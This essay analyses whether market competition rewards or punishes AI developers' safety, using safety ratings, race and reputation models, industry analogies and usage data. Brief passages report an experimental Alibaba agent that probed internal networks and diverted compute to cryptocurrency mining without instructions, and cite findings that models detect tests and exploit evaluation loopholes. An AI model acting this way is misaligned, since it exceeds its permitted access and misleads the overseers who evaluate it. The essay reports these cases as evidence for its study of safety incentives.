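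| Resistance to misuse by others | Third parties | Only through expert testing (credence) |
| Remaining under human control | Everyone | Possibly not until it fails (credence) |

Protections for third parties fall entirely into the credence rows. Protections for buyers are spread across all three kinds, but a developer's written terms are easier to judge than its conduct. For example, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million records, including users' conversations in plain text. Users could not have discovered this from the chatbot itself. DeepSeek secured the database within about half an hour of Wiz's first attempts to make contact.

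A buyer learns little about a model's safeguards by typing in a dangerous request and seeing whether the model refuses. People trying to misuse the model are more persistent than the buyer, and Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Buyers do see for themselves when the safeguards block a harmless request.

The surgeon in Darby and Karni's example knows whether the appendix was diseased, but AI developers often do not know how safe their own product is. They cannot fully predict what a model will do or see everything that customers do with it. Safety is therefore a harder case than ordinary credence goods, because even an honest developer often could not tell the buyer how safe the product is.

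### Hard cases

Anthropic has the highest grade in the Index but has also had some serious incidents. In September 2025 it detected what it called a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to try to break into about thirty targets, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic banned the accounts, alerted those affected and published a report, which critics said had too little technical detail. The harm from the attack counts against Anthropic, but detecting and disclosing it was good safety practice, and a developer that never looked for such attacks would have had a cleaner record.

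The other incident is harder to judge. Washington Post reporting suggested that Anthropic's model Claude may have been involved, as part of a military targeting system, in a February 2026 strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, that killed at least 175 people. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, and that such a use would not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. If he is right, Anthropic kept its commitments, but apparently even Anthropic still does not know whether it failed to prevent harm.

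Conversely, a developer with no safety policy may do little extreme harm if its models are too weak to help much with a sophisticated attack. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had published no safety framework when the Index's reviewers graded them, and DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the Institute chose which companies to cover. Under Winter's distinction between a firm's rule and its action, such a developer's actions look safe for now, but no rule keeps them safe, and they will change as its models improve. Its low level of harm therefore doesn't show that it is trustworthy.

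In the third case, from February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for a contract allowing any lawful use of its models. It insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, though it had worked with defense and intelligence agencies since 2024 and wanted to continue. Holding to a stated limit against a powerful customer is good evidence of trustworthiness, and it is unusually easy for outsiders to see.

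Whether the refusal is evidence of safety depends partly on values. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised in January that the military's AI would come "without ideological constraints", and people who share his view see such limits as politics. The refusal also may not have reduced overall harm. Two days after Amodei published it, OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks, and after a public backlash it added a ban on their intentional use for domestic surveillance. Because one developer's refusal can shift work to another, it is better evidence about that developer than about how much harm the industry does.

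Reliability makes safety hardest to measure because it is both a capability and a kind of safety. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, OpenAI's public safety hub reports how often the company's models make factual errors and produce harmful content. Customers want fewer errors whatever they think about safety, so a safety score that includes reliability will rise when the market rewards capability.

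In the second version of the previous section's three-developer example, buyers cared only about capability, and average safety fell from 4.2 to 4.0. Suppose that score measures only the protection of third parties, and that each developer's reliability equals its capability. An analyst who gave protection and reliability equal weight in a single score would see the average fall only from 6.10 to 6.08. If reliability made up 60% of the score, the average would rise from 6.48 to 6.50, and the analyst would conclude that the market had favored safer developers. It is better to count reliability as capability wherever buyers want it for getting their work done, and to assess the other parts of safety separately.

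### How the AI Safety Index grades developers

The AI Safety Index is the best-known attempt to give outsiders a judgment of AI developers' safety that they could not form themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition, Summer 2026, in July. In December, its home page still listed that edition and no winter one.

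Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The evidence came from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey, and collection ended on 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then each gave letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise.

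The Institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided which mattered most. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, on a scale from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and then averaged the six domains. Information sharing therefore counts as much as existential safety. The top company earned a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. Someone who worries mainly about extreme risks would see little difference between the leading companies.

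Averaging also hides disagreement among reviewers. Grades of B, C and D produce the same result as three Cs, and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. The numerical scores are safer to use than the letters, which exaggerate small differences. The highest overall score, 2.66, was a C+ because a B− starts at 2.7, and the report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its scorecard and a C+ in its text.

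By a rough count, 32 of the 37 indicators concern what companies do, publish or support, four measure how models behave on benchmarks, and one records harm through the history of major incidents. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) accordingly warns its business readers that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production.

A grade based on practices is useful only if companies do what they announce, and the reviewers doubted that they do. They found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The Institute concluded that stated commitments were an "unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The reviewers contrasted the public statements of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with Google's lack of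 cooperation on policy. They also criticized OpenAI for opposing a California AI safety bill and for reversing its position on Illinois legislation within a month.

Similar gaps appeared inside the companies. Meta's whistleblower policy scored reasonably well on paper, but the company had enforced an agreement that barred a person from criticizing it. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, so the tests came too late to catch dangers to or from its staff in that period. The leading companies had also weakened their pledges to pause development.

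These findings weaken the Index's own evidence. The Institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims, must assume that official reports are truthful, and often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety. It left out spending on protecting a model's internal data from theft because companies rarely disclose it. So a developer that publishes little will score badly even if it is careful, and publishing a lot may raise a careless developer's score above what it deserves. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and answering it was one of the indicators.

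The reviewers disagreed about what to infer from a lack of information. Some found "not much to evaluate" in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were also no reports of those companies retaliating against whistleblowers. Both interpretations are reasonable, and the choice between them would change a company's grade.

Reviewers' discretion has advantages, though. During a training run, an experimental Alibaba agent began probing the company's internal networks and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, without instructions to do either. Alibaba's firewall caught the activity, and its researchers described it in a paper. Under a fixed formula that deducted points for incidents, Alibaba would have lost points for this disclosure, but the reviewers credited it with handling the problem properly.

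Mistral, which came last, objected on different grounds. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, it told the news agency AFP that the Index's framework does not suit its way of developing AI. Mistral releases open models, which users can download and modify. The objection is partly reasonable, since a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that runs on other people's computers. But this makes testing before release more important, and Mistral failed the domain that covers testing.

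The Institute's views also shape the Index. The Institute campaigns for AI policy, and one indicator records whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A developer that tested thoroughly but thought such a ban unwise would look worse on that indicator. The panel chose its own weights, so nobody outside it can tell how much the indicator affected the results.

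### Other ratings and outside checks

AI Lab Watch (2025), a one-person project by Zach Stein-Perlman, used fixed, published weights instead. Its July 2025 ratings covered seven companies in seven categories, with 27% of the weight on risk assessment, 21% on preventing models from scheming against their developers, and the rest on matters such as security and safety research. Anthropic's overall score of 27% consists mostly of about 12 points from risk assessment and 9.5 from supporting safety research. Because the weights are published, readers can recalculate the scores with their own. If all seven categories are weighted equally, Anthropic still leads, with about 26% to Google DeepMind's 20%. Readers cannot check the Index this way below the level of domains. AI Lab Watch's underlying scores still depended on one person's judgment, however.

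The French nonprofit SaferAI rates companies' published safety frameworks. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), it scored them on 65 criteria, from 0% for not mentioning a principle to 100% for exemplary measures. Its ratings so depend on what companies write down even more than the Index's do.

Anthropic led all three ratings, but they are not independent of each other. The Institute took the indicators and much of the evidence for its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI, and used AI Lab Watch's record of safety research in its existential safety domain. If companies' documents mislead one rater, they will probably mislead the others.

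Gray Swan's tests avoid this problem by examining models directly, and they cover newer models than the Index did. The Index's reviewers saw evidence on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which OpenAI and Anthropic had replaced by the end of the year. But Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it rates. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a profile in Forbes' Bosnian edition, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the developers Gray Swan serves, and notes that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 further benchmarks with Nvidia, but that partnership evidently did not lead to lenient results for Nvidia's model, which had a 94.3% failure rate.

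Outsiders may soon see more of what happens inside AI developers. *AI #197*, by the blogger thezvi, mentions that OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, a body concerned with advanced AI, gave leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor with access to unreleased models and internal incident reports could check much that the Index's reviewers had to take on trust. But the developers will be paying these auditors, and the reviewers had already objected that outside testers were less independent when OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid them.

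## Why competition might punish safety, and why it might pay for it

Better information about developers helps the careful ones only if somebody rewards their care. Pessimists about competition say that safety slows a developer down in a race that the fastest wins, while optimists say that firms that keep their promises win repeat customers and can charge more. Each conclusion follows from its premises, so the disagreement is mostly about which premises fit AI.

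### Why careful developers might lose

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, made the pessimistic argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They believe that many AI companies would like to run fewer risks but may cut corners for fear of falling behind one another.

The argument that competition might punish safety starts from the cost of safety. A responsible developer spends more on data, testing and research, accepts limits on what it builds, and must be willing to delay a release or abandon a project. A careless rival can put the same money and staff into a faster system.

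Safety does not always slow a developer down, though, because buyers sometimes count it as part of performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe the trade-off with an equation for s, the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster:

s = A X^α / p^θ

Suppose a developer's odds of avoiding disaster are AX^α/p^θ, where X is the computing power spent on safety, p is the system's performance, α shows how well safety responds to spending, θ shows how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, and A is a constant. If α is 0.5 and performance also grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it, a developer that quadruples both budgets doubles its performance. Its odds of avoiding disaster halve if θ is 2, despite the larger safety budget, but double if θ is 0. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low or even negative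 where only safe systems sell, as with self-driving cars. This seems plausible for safety that protects the buyer. Safeguards against misuse by strangers are more likely to have a high θ, since a more capable model gives a criminal more help.

The next premise is that being first is very valuable. The first company to build a new kind of system can patent it or keep it secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, also find strong first-mover advantages, though a leader has to keep investing to hold them. Because a leading model is expensive to train but cheap to run, they expect one or a few producers to dominate.

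Askell and colleagues admit that this premise may be false. Companies that come later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for clearer regulation, and some economists think these advantages usually outweigh the leader's. AI development may also have no finish line, in which case developers race to stay ahead, and one with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. Vipra and Korinek add that a dominant producer might take better care than several producers under pressure to release quickly. But because a dominant producer's customers have few alternatives, Vipra and Korinek want regulators to set quality standards.

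Developers also have less reason to prevent harm that falls on other people. Askell and colleagues mention Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the owners. Their AI example is facial recognition, which a government might use to suppress political speech. A company that built in safeguards would bear the cost while others benefited. Microsoft therefore asked for regulation that would bind its competitors too.

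Many people inside AI companies care about such harm even when it costs the company nothing. Askell and colleagues call a company that cares only about profit a worst case, and they don't think real companies are like that. But Alchian's argument implies that good motives protect the public only while the companies that have them stay in business.

Even if all three premises hold, careful developers fall behind only when their rivals take less care. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, and expect cooperation to be easier when developers trust each other, gain a lot by cooperating, and lose little if a rival cheats.

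### A race between two developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models AI development as a game. Two developers race to complete W rounds of development, and the first to finish wins a prize B, which represents leadership in some field of AI. In each round they also divide a market worth b in proportion to their speed. A careful developer pays a safety cost c each round. A careless one avoids this cost and works s times as fast, so it needs only W/s rounds. But with probability p it has a disaster and loses everything it has earned. Its carelessness may also be discovered in any round, in which case it earns nothing from the market that round.

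In one of their examples, W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and the chance of exposure is 50% a round. Two careful developers finish together and split the prize, so each earns 50 per round from it, plus 1 from the market after paying for safety. A careless developer racing a careful one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time and earns about 151 per round if it avoids disaster. Two careless developers earn about 77 each per round if they avoid disaster. The table shows average earnings per round after allowing for the chance of disaster.

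| Chance of disaster | Both careful | Careful, against a careless rival | Careless, against a careful rival | Both careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 2 | 121 | 61 |
| 60% | 51 | 2 | 60 | 31 |
| 90% | 51 | 2 | 15 | 8 |

When the chance of disaster is 60%, a developer earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does. It earns 60 instead of 51 if the rival is careful, and 31 instead of 2 if the rival is careless. Both therefore end up careless and earn 31 each, though each would have earned 51 if both had been careful. When the chance is 20%, they earn more if both are careless than if both are careful. When it is 90%, a developer does best by behaving as its rival does.

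Han and colleagues then suppose a population of developers who sometimes compare earnings and tend to copy whoever earns more. The behavior that spreads more easily is the one that earns more on average against an even mix of careful and careless rivals. If the prize is much larger than everything else, a careful developer earns B/2W against a careful rival and almost nothing against a careless one. A careless developer earns (1 − p)sB/W against a careful rival and half that against a careless one. Care therefore spreads if

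1/2 > (1 − p)(s + s/2), which means p > 1 − 1/(3s)

Developers as a group earn more by being careful if

1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, which means p > 1 − 1/s

With two developers and s = 1.5, the group does better with care once the chance of disaster passes 33%, but care spreads only above 78%. Between these thresholds, carelessness spreads even though it leaves all the developers worse off. This range grows with the number of competitors, and with five developers care spreads only above 94%. The range narrows if cutting corners brings a very large gain in speed. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) covers speeds up to s = 5, and at that speed the same formulas for two developers give thresholds of 80% and 93%.

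The direct cost of safety, c, hardly matters in this race. Doubling it lowers the earnings of two careful developers from 51 to 50, while a careful developer who is slower than a careless rival loses the entire prize. A government would therefore change little by paying for everyone's safety tests, and much more by making everyone wait for the results.

In a long race, by contrast, the prize is so distant that developers depend on their yearly sales, and a developer can start out careful and then copy whatever its rival did in the previous round. A careless rival gains an advantage in only one round before the other responds. With b = 4, c = 1 and no chance of exposure, Han and colleagues find that such conditional developers outcompete careless ones when the chance of disaster is above 25%, though developers as a group would earn more by being careless until that chance reaches 50%. They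 conclude that governments may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking in a long race.

This conclusion seems to depend on an oddity in their equations, in which the conditional developer never risks disaster, even while it copies a careless rival. If it faced the same risk as the rival, its threshold would rise from 25% to 50%, and the behavior that spreads would be the one with the highest payoff for the group. In a long race, neither more risk nor more caution would then make the developers better off as a group.

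"Best" here means best for the developers. In the main model, a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. An extension adds harm to competitors, but neither version includes harm to the public. When the chance of disaster is 20%, each developer earns about 10 more per round by being careless. The expected harm to outsiders would exceed this gain if a disaster did them more than 51 worth of harm in the same units, which is only as much as a careful developer earns. Competition therefore conflicts with the public interest over a wider range than the one in which developers harm themselves.

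Imitation is a form of adaptation, but the same payoffs would also cause selection among firms, because a careful developer that loses the prize has less money to spend on growth.

### Why a firm might keep its promises

Customers have almost no role in the race model, but the optimistic argument depends on them. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that a price above cost gives a firm something to lose if it breaks a promise of quality that no court would enforce. Carl Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, described this premium as the return on an earlier investment. A new firm has to sell good products below full price because buyers do not yet trust it, and the premium later repays it.

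Suppose a firm sells one unit per period at price P. High quality costs c_H to produce and low quality costs c_L. Buyers can't tell them apart when they buy, so a firm that secretly switches to low quality saves c_H − c_L. With probability q, buyers find out by the end of the period and all leave for good. The firm then loses a profit of P − c_H in every later period. If the interest rate is r, that stream of profits is worth (P − c_H)/r. Keeping quality high is the better choice if the expected loss from cheating is at least as large as the saving:

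q(P − c_H)/r ≥ c_H − c_L

Solving for the price gives

P ≥ c_H + r(c_H − c_L)/q

Suppose high quality costs 60, low quality costs 50 and the interest rate is 10%. If buyers always detect cheating, the firm needs to charge only 61, a premium of 1 over its cost. If they detect it 5% of the time, it must charge 80, a premium of 20.

Buyers also have to be willing to pay this price. If they can get the low-quality product at its cost of 50, they will pay 80 for the better one only if they value the extra quality at 30 or more. Someone who values it at 25 will buy the cheap product, even though the better one costs only 10 more to make. Poor detection can therefore eliminate a safe product that firms could sell profitably if buyers could see its quality.

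Fierce price competition can have the same effect. If rivals push the price of the high-quality product down to 65, a firm with a 5% chance of being caught gains more by cheating than it expects to lose. Buyers who understand this would distrust any firm that promised high quality at 65. On this theory, price wars between AI developers make buyers distrust their promises even if no developer intends to break them.

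### Harms that are rare, unseen or catastrophic

Careful firms have accidents too, and customers may not be able to tell bad luck from cheating. If h is the chance per period that customers desert an honest firm, the necessary premium becomes

(r + h)(c_H − c_L)/(q − h)

The honest firm's reputation now lasts only until its first accident, so it is worth less. Cheating also adds less to the risk of losing that reputation. With q at 5% and h at 1%, the premium rises from 20 to 27.5. The premium is much larger for rare harms. If precautions reduce the yearly chance of a serious accident from 1% to 0.1%, and customers leave any firm that has one, the firm needs a premium of about 112 to make precautions that cost 10 worthwhile.

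If nobody ever traces a harm to the developer, q is zero and no premium is large enough. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge directly. A developer may break a promise of safety without knowing it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

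Customers may also learn of a harm but stay with the firm because it happened to someone else. If they learn of a harm 5% of the time and only one in ten then leaves, the effect on the firm is the same as if q were 0.5%, and the premium in the example rises from 20 to 200. This is a serious weakness in the theory when safety protects third parties, because the theory relies on buyers punishing firms for poor quality that they experience themselves.

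The market's power to punish a catastrophe is also limited because a firm cannot lose more than it has. With a premium of 20 and an interest rate of 0.1, each yearly sale gives the firm future profits worth 200. Customers can take away at most those profits, whether the accident costs other people a thousand or a billion. Courts can also take the firm's other assets, but they cannot make a bankrupt firm pay for the rest of the damage. If a disaster led governments to close the whole industry, careful firms would lose their business too, so their care would give them no advantage over the firm responsible.

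The premium also depends on how long the firm expects to stay in business. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a rival's breakthrough makes the firm's product worthless, however well the firm has behaved. With a 5% chance of detection, the necessary premium rises from 20 to 75, because the firm has less future business to protect. A race of the kind Han and colleagues describe therefore weakens the incentive to protect a reputation as well as rewarding speed. Without the breakthrough risk, expected profit growth of 5% a year lowers the premium from 20 to about 9.5. AI developers probably have both fast-growing sales and a real chance of falling behind for good, and it is hard to say which matters more.

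### Who pays for safety in an AI supply chain

Many people use AI through another company, such as a travel agency whose booking chatbot runs on a large developer's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a chain in which one provider supplies a model to several competing firms. Accidents, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, cost these firms money through lost reputation and fines. The provider and the firms can both pay for extra safety training, which has diminishing returns.

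Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's combined profits. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Those sales benefit the firm but not the industry as a whole, since they would have happened anyway.

The size of the effect depends on the number of firms, m, and on how easily one firm's product can replace another's, γ, which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. The gain to a single firm from cutting its costs exceeds the gain to the industry by a factor of

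(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

With five firms and γ = 0.5, the factor is 2.33. If accidents fall in inverse proportion to the amount of safety training, investment in that training grows with the square root of this factor, so each firm does about 53% more safety training than would maximize industry profit.

This result is encouraging, but maximum profit for the industry is a low standard. In the same example, the firms invest about 3% less than would be best for profits and consumers' benefits combined, and this measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. More competitors may not mean more safety training, because competition also reduces the profits that make the training worthwhile. Each of the five firms invests about 17% less than it would if there were only two.

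The provider has weaker incentives. In the main model, nobody blames it for accidents, and it invests in safety only because it can charge more for a safer model. It negotiates with each firm separately and receives only part of the value of its safety work, so it may invest too little. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they can't arrange this when each negotiates separately. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are in the provider's position when they sell models to other businesses, so the encouraging result applies to their customers rather than to them.

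Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If the law only moves some existing costs from the firms to the provider, the provider passes them back through higher fees and safety investment stays the same. New liability can increase investment, provided training can prevent the accidents. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, so the model covers only everyday failures, where the reputation argument is already strongest.

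Reputation can also put a company at a disadvantage. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies a market where an unsafe model could damage an established company's reputation more than a newcomer's. Each company trains a model on two partly conflicting objectives, performance and safety. If L measures the conflict and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on performance, then even with unlimited data the model falls short by (1 − α)²L on performance and α²L on safety.

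Suppose L is 1 and the public tolerates a safety shortfall of 0.25 from the established company and 0.64 from a newcomer. The established company can then set α no higher than 0.5, which leaves a performance shortfall of 0.25. The newcomer can set α at 0.8, which leaves a performance shortfall of only 0.04. More data cannot remove the established company's performance shortfall, which comes from the compromise between its objectives, so a newcomer can match its performance with far less data.

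The paper presents this as good for competition, because it makes the market easier to enter. It is worse for safety, because customers who care about performance will move toward whichever company the public watches least. The newcomer would presumably lose this advantage as it became better known. The mathematics describes linear regression, which is much simpler than training large language models, so it shows how the effect could arise but gives little idea of its size.

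### Airlines, recalls and emissions tests

Other industries provide decades of evidence on both arguments. Airlines should be a good test of the reputation argument, since crashes are highly visible and passengers have strong reason to care about safety. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman studied fatal crashes of US airlines between 1960 and 1985. After a crash, the airline's shares lost about 1% of their value on average, or $4.5 million in 1985 dollars. They found little sign that passengers avoided the airline before the government deregulated the industry in 1978, and only weak evidence that they did afterwards.

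If we value a life at $1 million, a crash that kills 50 people costs $50 million in lives alone, about eleven times the average loss to shareholders. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because insurers pay compensation and then raise the airline's premiums. But shareholders bore only a small part of the harm, so regulators, courts and pilots' own wish to survive must explain much of airlines' safety.

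Investors seem to distinguish between kinds of crash. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) found that an airline's shares fell after crashes for which it was at fault, but not reliably after others. In the formula, careful airlines have a low h. Investors can make this distinction because the cause of a plane crash usually becomes public. But when a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack, investigators may never learn which model helped, or whether a more careful developer would have stopped it.

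Recalls show a stronger market response, though it often also hurts firms that had no recall. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that shareholders of drug and car companies lost much more than the direct cost of a recall, and that competitors' shares fell too. Other economists re-examined the car recalls in 1988 and found little evidence of such losses, so the result is more secure for drugs.

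Toys provide a clearer example of the damage to competitors. In 2007, US regulators announced a wave of toy recalls, mostly for lead in products made in China. In *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, Seth Freedman, Melissa Kearney and Mara Lederman (2012) found that sales of infant and preschool toys that Christmas season fell by about 25% compared with earlier years, even for manufacturers that had recalled nothing.

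A market can punish unsafe products severely in this way without favoring safer firms. If one maker's sales fall by 25% and its competitors' sales fall by the same percentage, market shares do not change. Every firm then has a reason to want the whole industry to be safe, but a weaker reason to pay for its own precautions. An AI accident might well have the same effect, since few customers know how developers' safeguards differ.

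Vehicle-emissions testing shows how competition can work against safety when customers do not want it. Many US states require drivers to pass an emissions test, often at a private garage. The driver pays and wants to pass, while the people who breathe the air want an honest test. Thomas Hubbard found in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002) that California drivers were about 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them.

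Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, then studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. State rules limited what garages could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways they could compete. As the theory of reputation predicts, garages earned repeat business by giving customers the passing grades they wanted, even though this harmed the public.

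A user who wants a chatbot to answer every question is in a similar position to these drivers, and so is an AI developer choosing its own safety auditor. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a proposal for governments to license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The paper adds these regulators to the race game and lets each decide whether to invest in detecting unsafe conduct. Without government money, the regulators choose not to, because good tools and staff cost more than they bring in. A flat payment doesn't help if the government cannot tell good regulators from bad ones, since the bad ones collect it too.

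Paying regulators only for the violations they catch also fails. AI companies learn to behave well when they face a capable regulator, which then has no violations to catch and earns nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators in every case except when they miss unsafe behavior they should have found. New York's garages had the opposite incentive, because they lost customers when they found problems.

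### The "race to the top"

Anthropic's founders accept much of the pessimistic argument but think that one company can change how others compete. The company lists igniting a "race to the top on safety" among its values. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei described this as setting an example that puts pressure on other developers to follow. He mentioned interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which Anthropic funded for years when it had no commercial use. He said this work attracted researchers and other companies then began similar work. He accepted that Anthropic loses its advantage when others copy it and said this was the purpose.

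The argument that competition can favor safety depends on someone rewarding the first developer that takes more care. Employees may be better placed to do this than customers, because they can see much more easily whether a company follows its own rules. Talented researchers are also scarce, and a developer that loses them falls behind. Safer developers can therefore gain an advantage in hiring even if customers won't pay more for a reputation for safety. This advantage is weaker if researchers care more about pay or about working on the most powerful models.

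Anthropic also has to compete at the frontier, since rivals have little reason to copy a company that doesn't threaten their business. But this adds a competitor to the race. In the model by Han and colleagues, care spreads once risk passes a threshold, and going from four developers to five raises that threshold from 92% to 94%.

In a model by Jensen and colleagues, giving cheaper computing power to a developer that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely. The help can bring developers closer together in ability, and both then cut corners to win. It reduces the risk more reliably when the developer is much more concerned than its rivals, or when it gets so far ahead that it can slow down and still win. The case for backing a safer developer thus depends on how much safer it is, and the published grades are too crude to show that.

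Finally, rivals have to copy the right things. Like Alchian's imitators, they may copy what is easy, such as publishing a safety policy, and skip the thorough testing. Whether rivals did follow Anthropic's policies is a separate factual question.

The value of a race to the top also depends on who can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues consider two possibilities. If each of two developers independently has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that neither causes one is 81%. If one developer raises its chance to 99%, the combined chance rises only to 89%, however many customers that developer wins, unless the other developer copies it or leaves the market. If instead only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, the safer developer's chance of winning matters much more. The overall chance of avoiding disaster is 94.5% if the safer developer has an even chance of winning,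 and 97.2% if it has an 80% chance.

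## What buyers of AI respond to

The reputation argument works only if customers notice how a developer behaves and leave when they dislike it. Most of the evidence on why AI customers switch comes from OpenRouter, a company that gives programmers access to hundreds of models through one connection. The programmers pay by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word, and can easily change to another developer's model. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes, so outsiders can see customers move between rivals.

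Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that the marketplace accounts for just under 1% of the market for running AI models. Its customers are also unusual. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, describe them as app developers who tend to be young and at startups, and report that programming made up nearly half of recent use. The data leave out people who use ChatGPT's own app and large companies that buy directly from a developer. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, covers consumers with a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants.

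### Capability

Customers on OpenRouter adopt better models within weeks. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked the daily use of 249 models from January to April 2025 and examined the releases of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After each release, use of the new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks.

New models sometimes gained use without taking it from rivals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped immediately, but use of models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta showed no obvious change. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, overtook every model Fradkin compared it with, yet none of them visibly lost use. He infers that customers see models as different in kind as well as quality.

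Buyers also kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Claude cost $3 per million input tokens to Gemini's $1.25 and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark to Gemini's 72.9%. This was partly because Google was limiting use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was new at the time. Fradkin suggests that Claude may also have had strengths that benchmarks miss, a better brand, or a closer fit with popular coding tools.

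His graphs probably understate how much share rivals lose to new models. Daily use of OpenRouter grew from 50 billion to 250 billion tokens over those three months. At a steady pace, it would double roughly every 39 days. A rival whose use held level for that long would lose half its share, which counts as low fitness in the share equation.

Demirer and colleagues extended the analysis to December 2025 and found rapid turnover. The ten most used models that month handled about 60% of all tokens, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the marketplace at some point in the year. The price of matching GPT-4, the best model of 2023, had fallen about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly level through 2025 because they moved to better models. The median token came from a model that scored 0.30 on a combined index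 of benchmarks in January and 0.44 in December.

But in December, nine-tenths of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less, although the most capable model scored above 0.7. The models used for programming had an average score of 0.51, while those used for translation averaged 0.32. The reward for capability, b in the earlier regression, therefore seems to be large for difficult work and small for easy work. Consumers also choose by task. Only 7% of Zou's respondents rely mainly on Claude, but 33% of those who use AI for coding choose Claude for it, close to the 39% who choose ChatGPT.

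Releasing a model early may matter as much as its quality. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that about 40% of OpenRouter customers who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later, a much larger share than among customers who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues argue that the first model to make a task possible keeps the customers who needed it, because they build their systems around it. Another possible explanation is that the keenest users try a model first and would have stayed anyway. If Aubakirova and colleagues are right, a developer that delays a release for more testing loses some customers for years, as the pessimists about competition fear.

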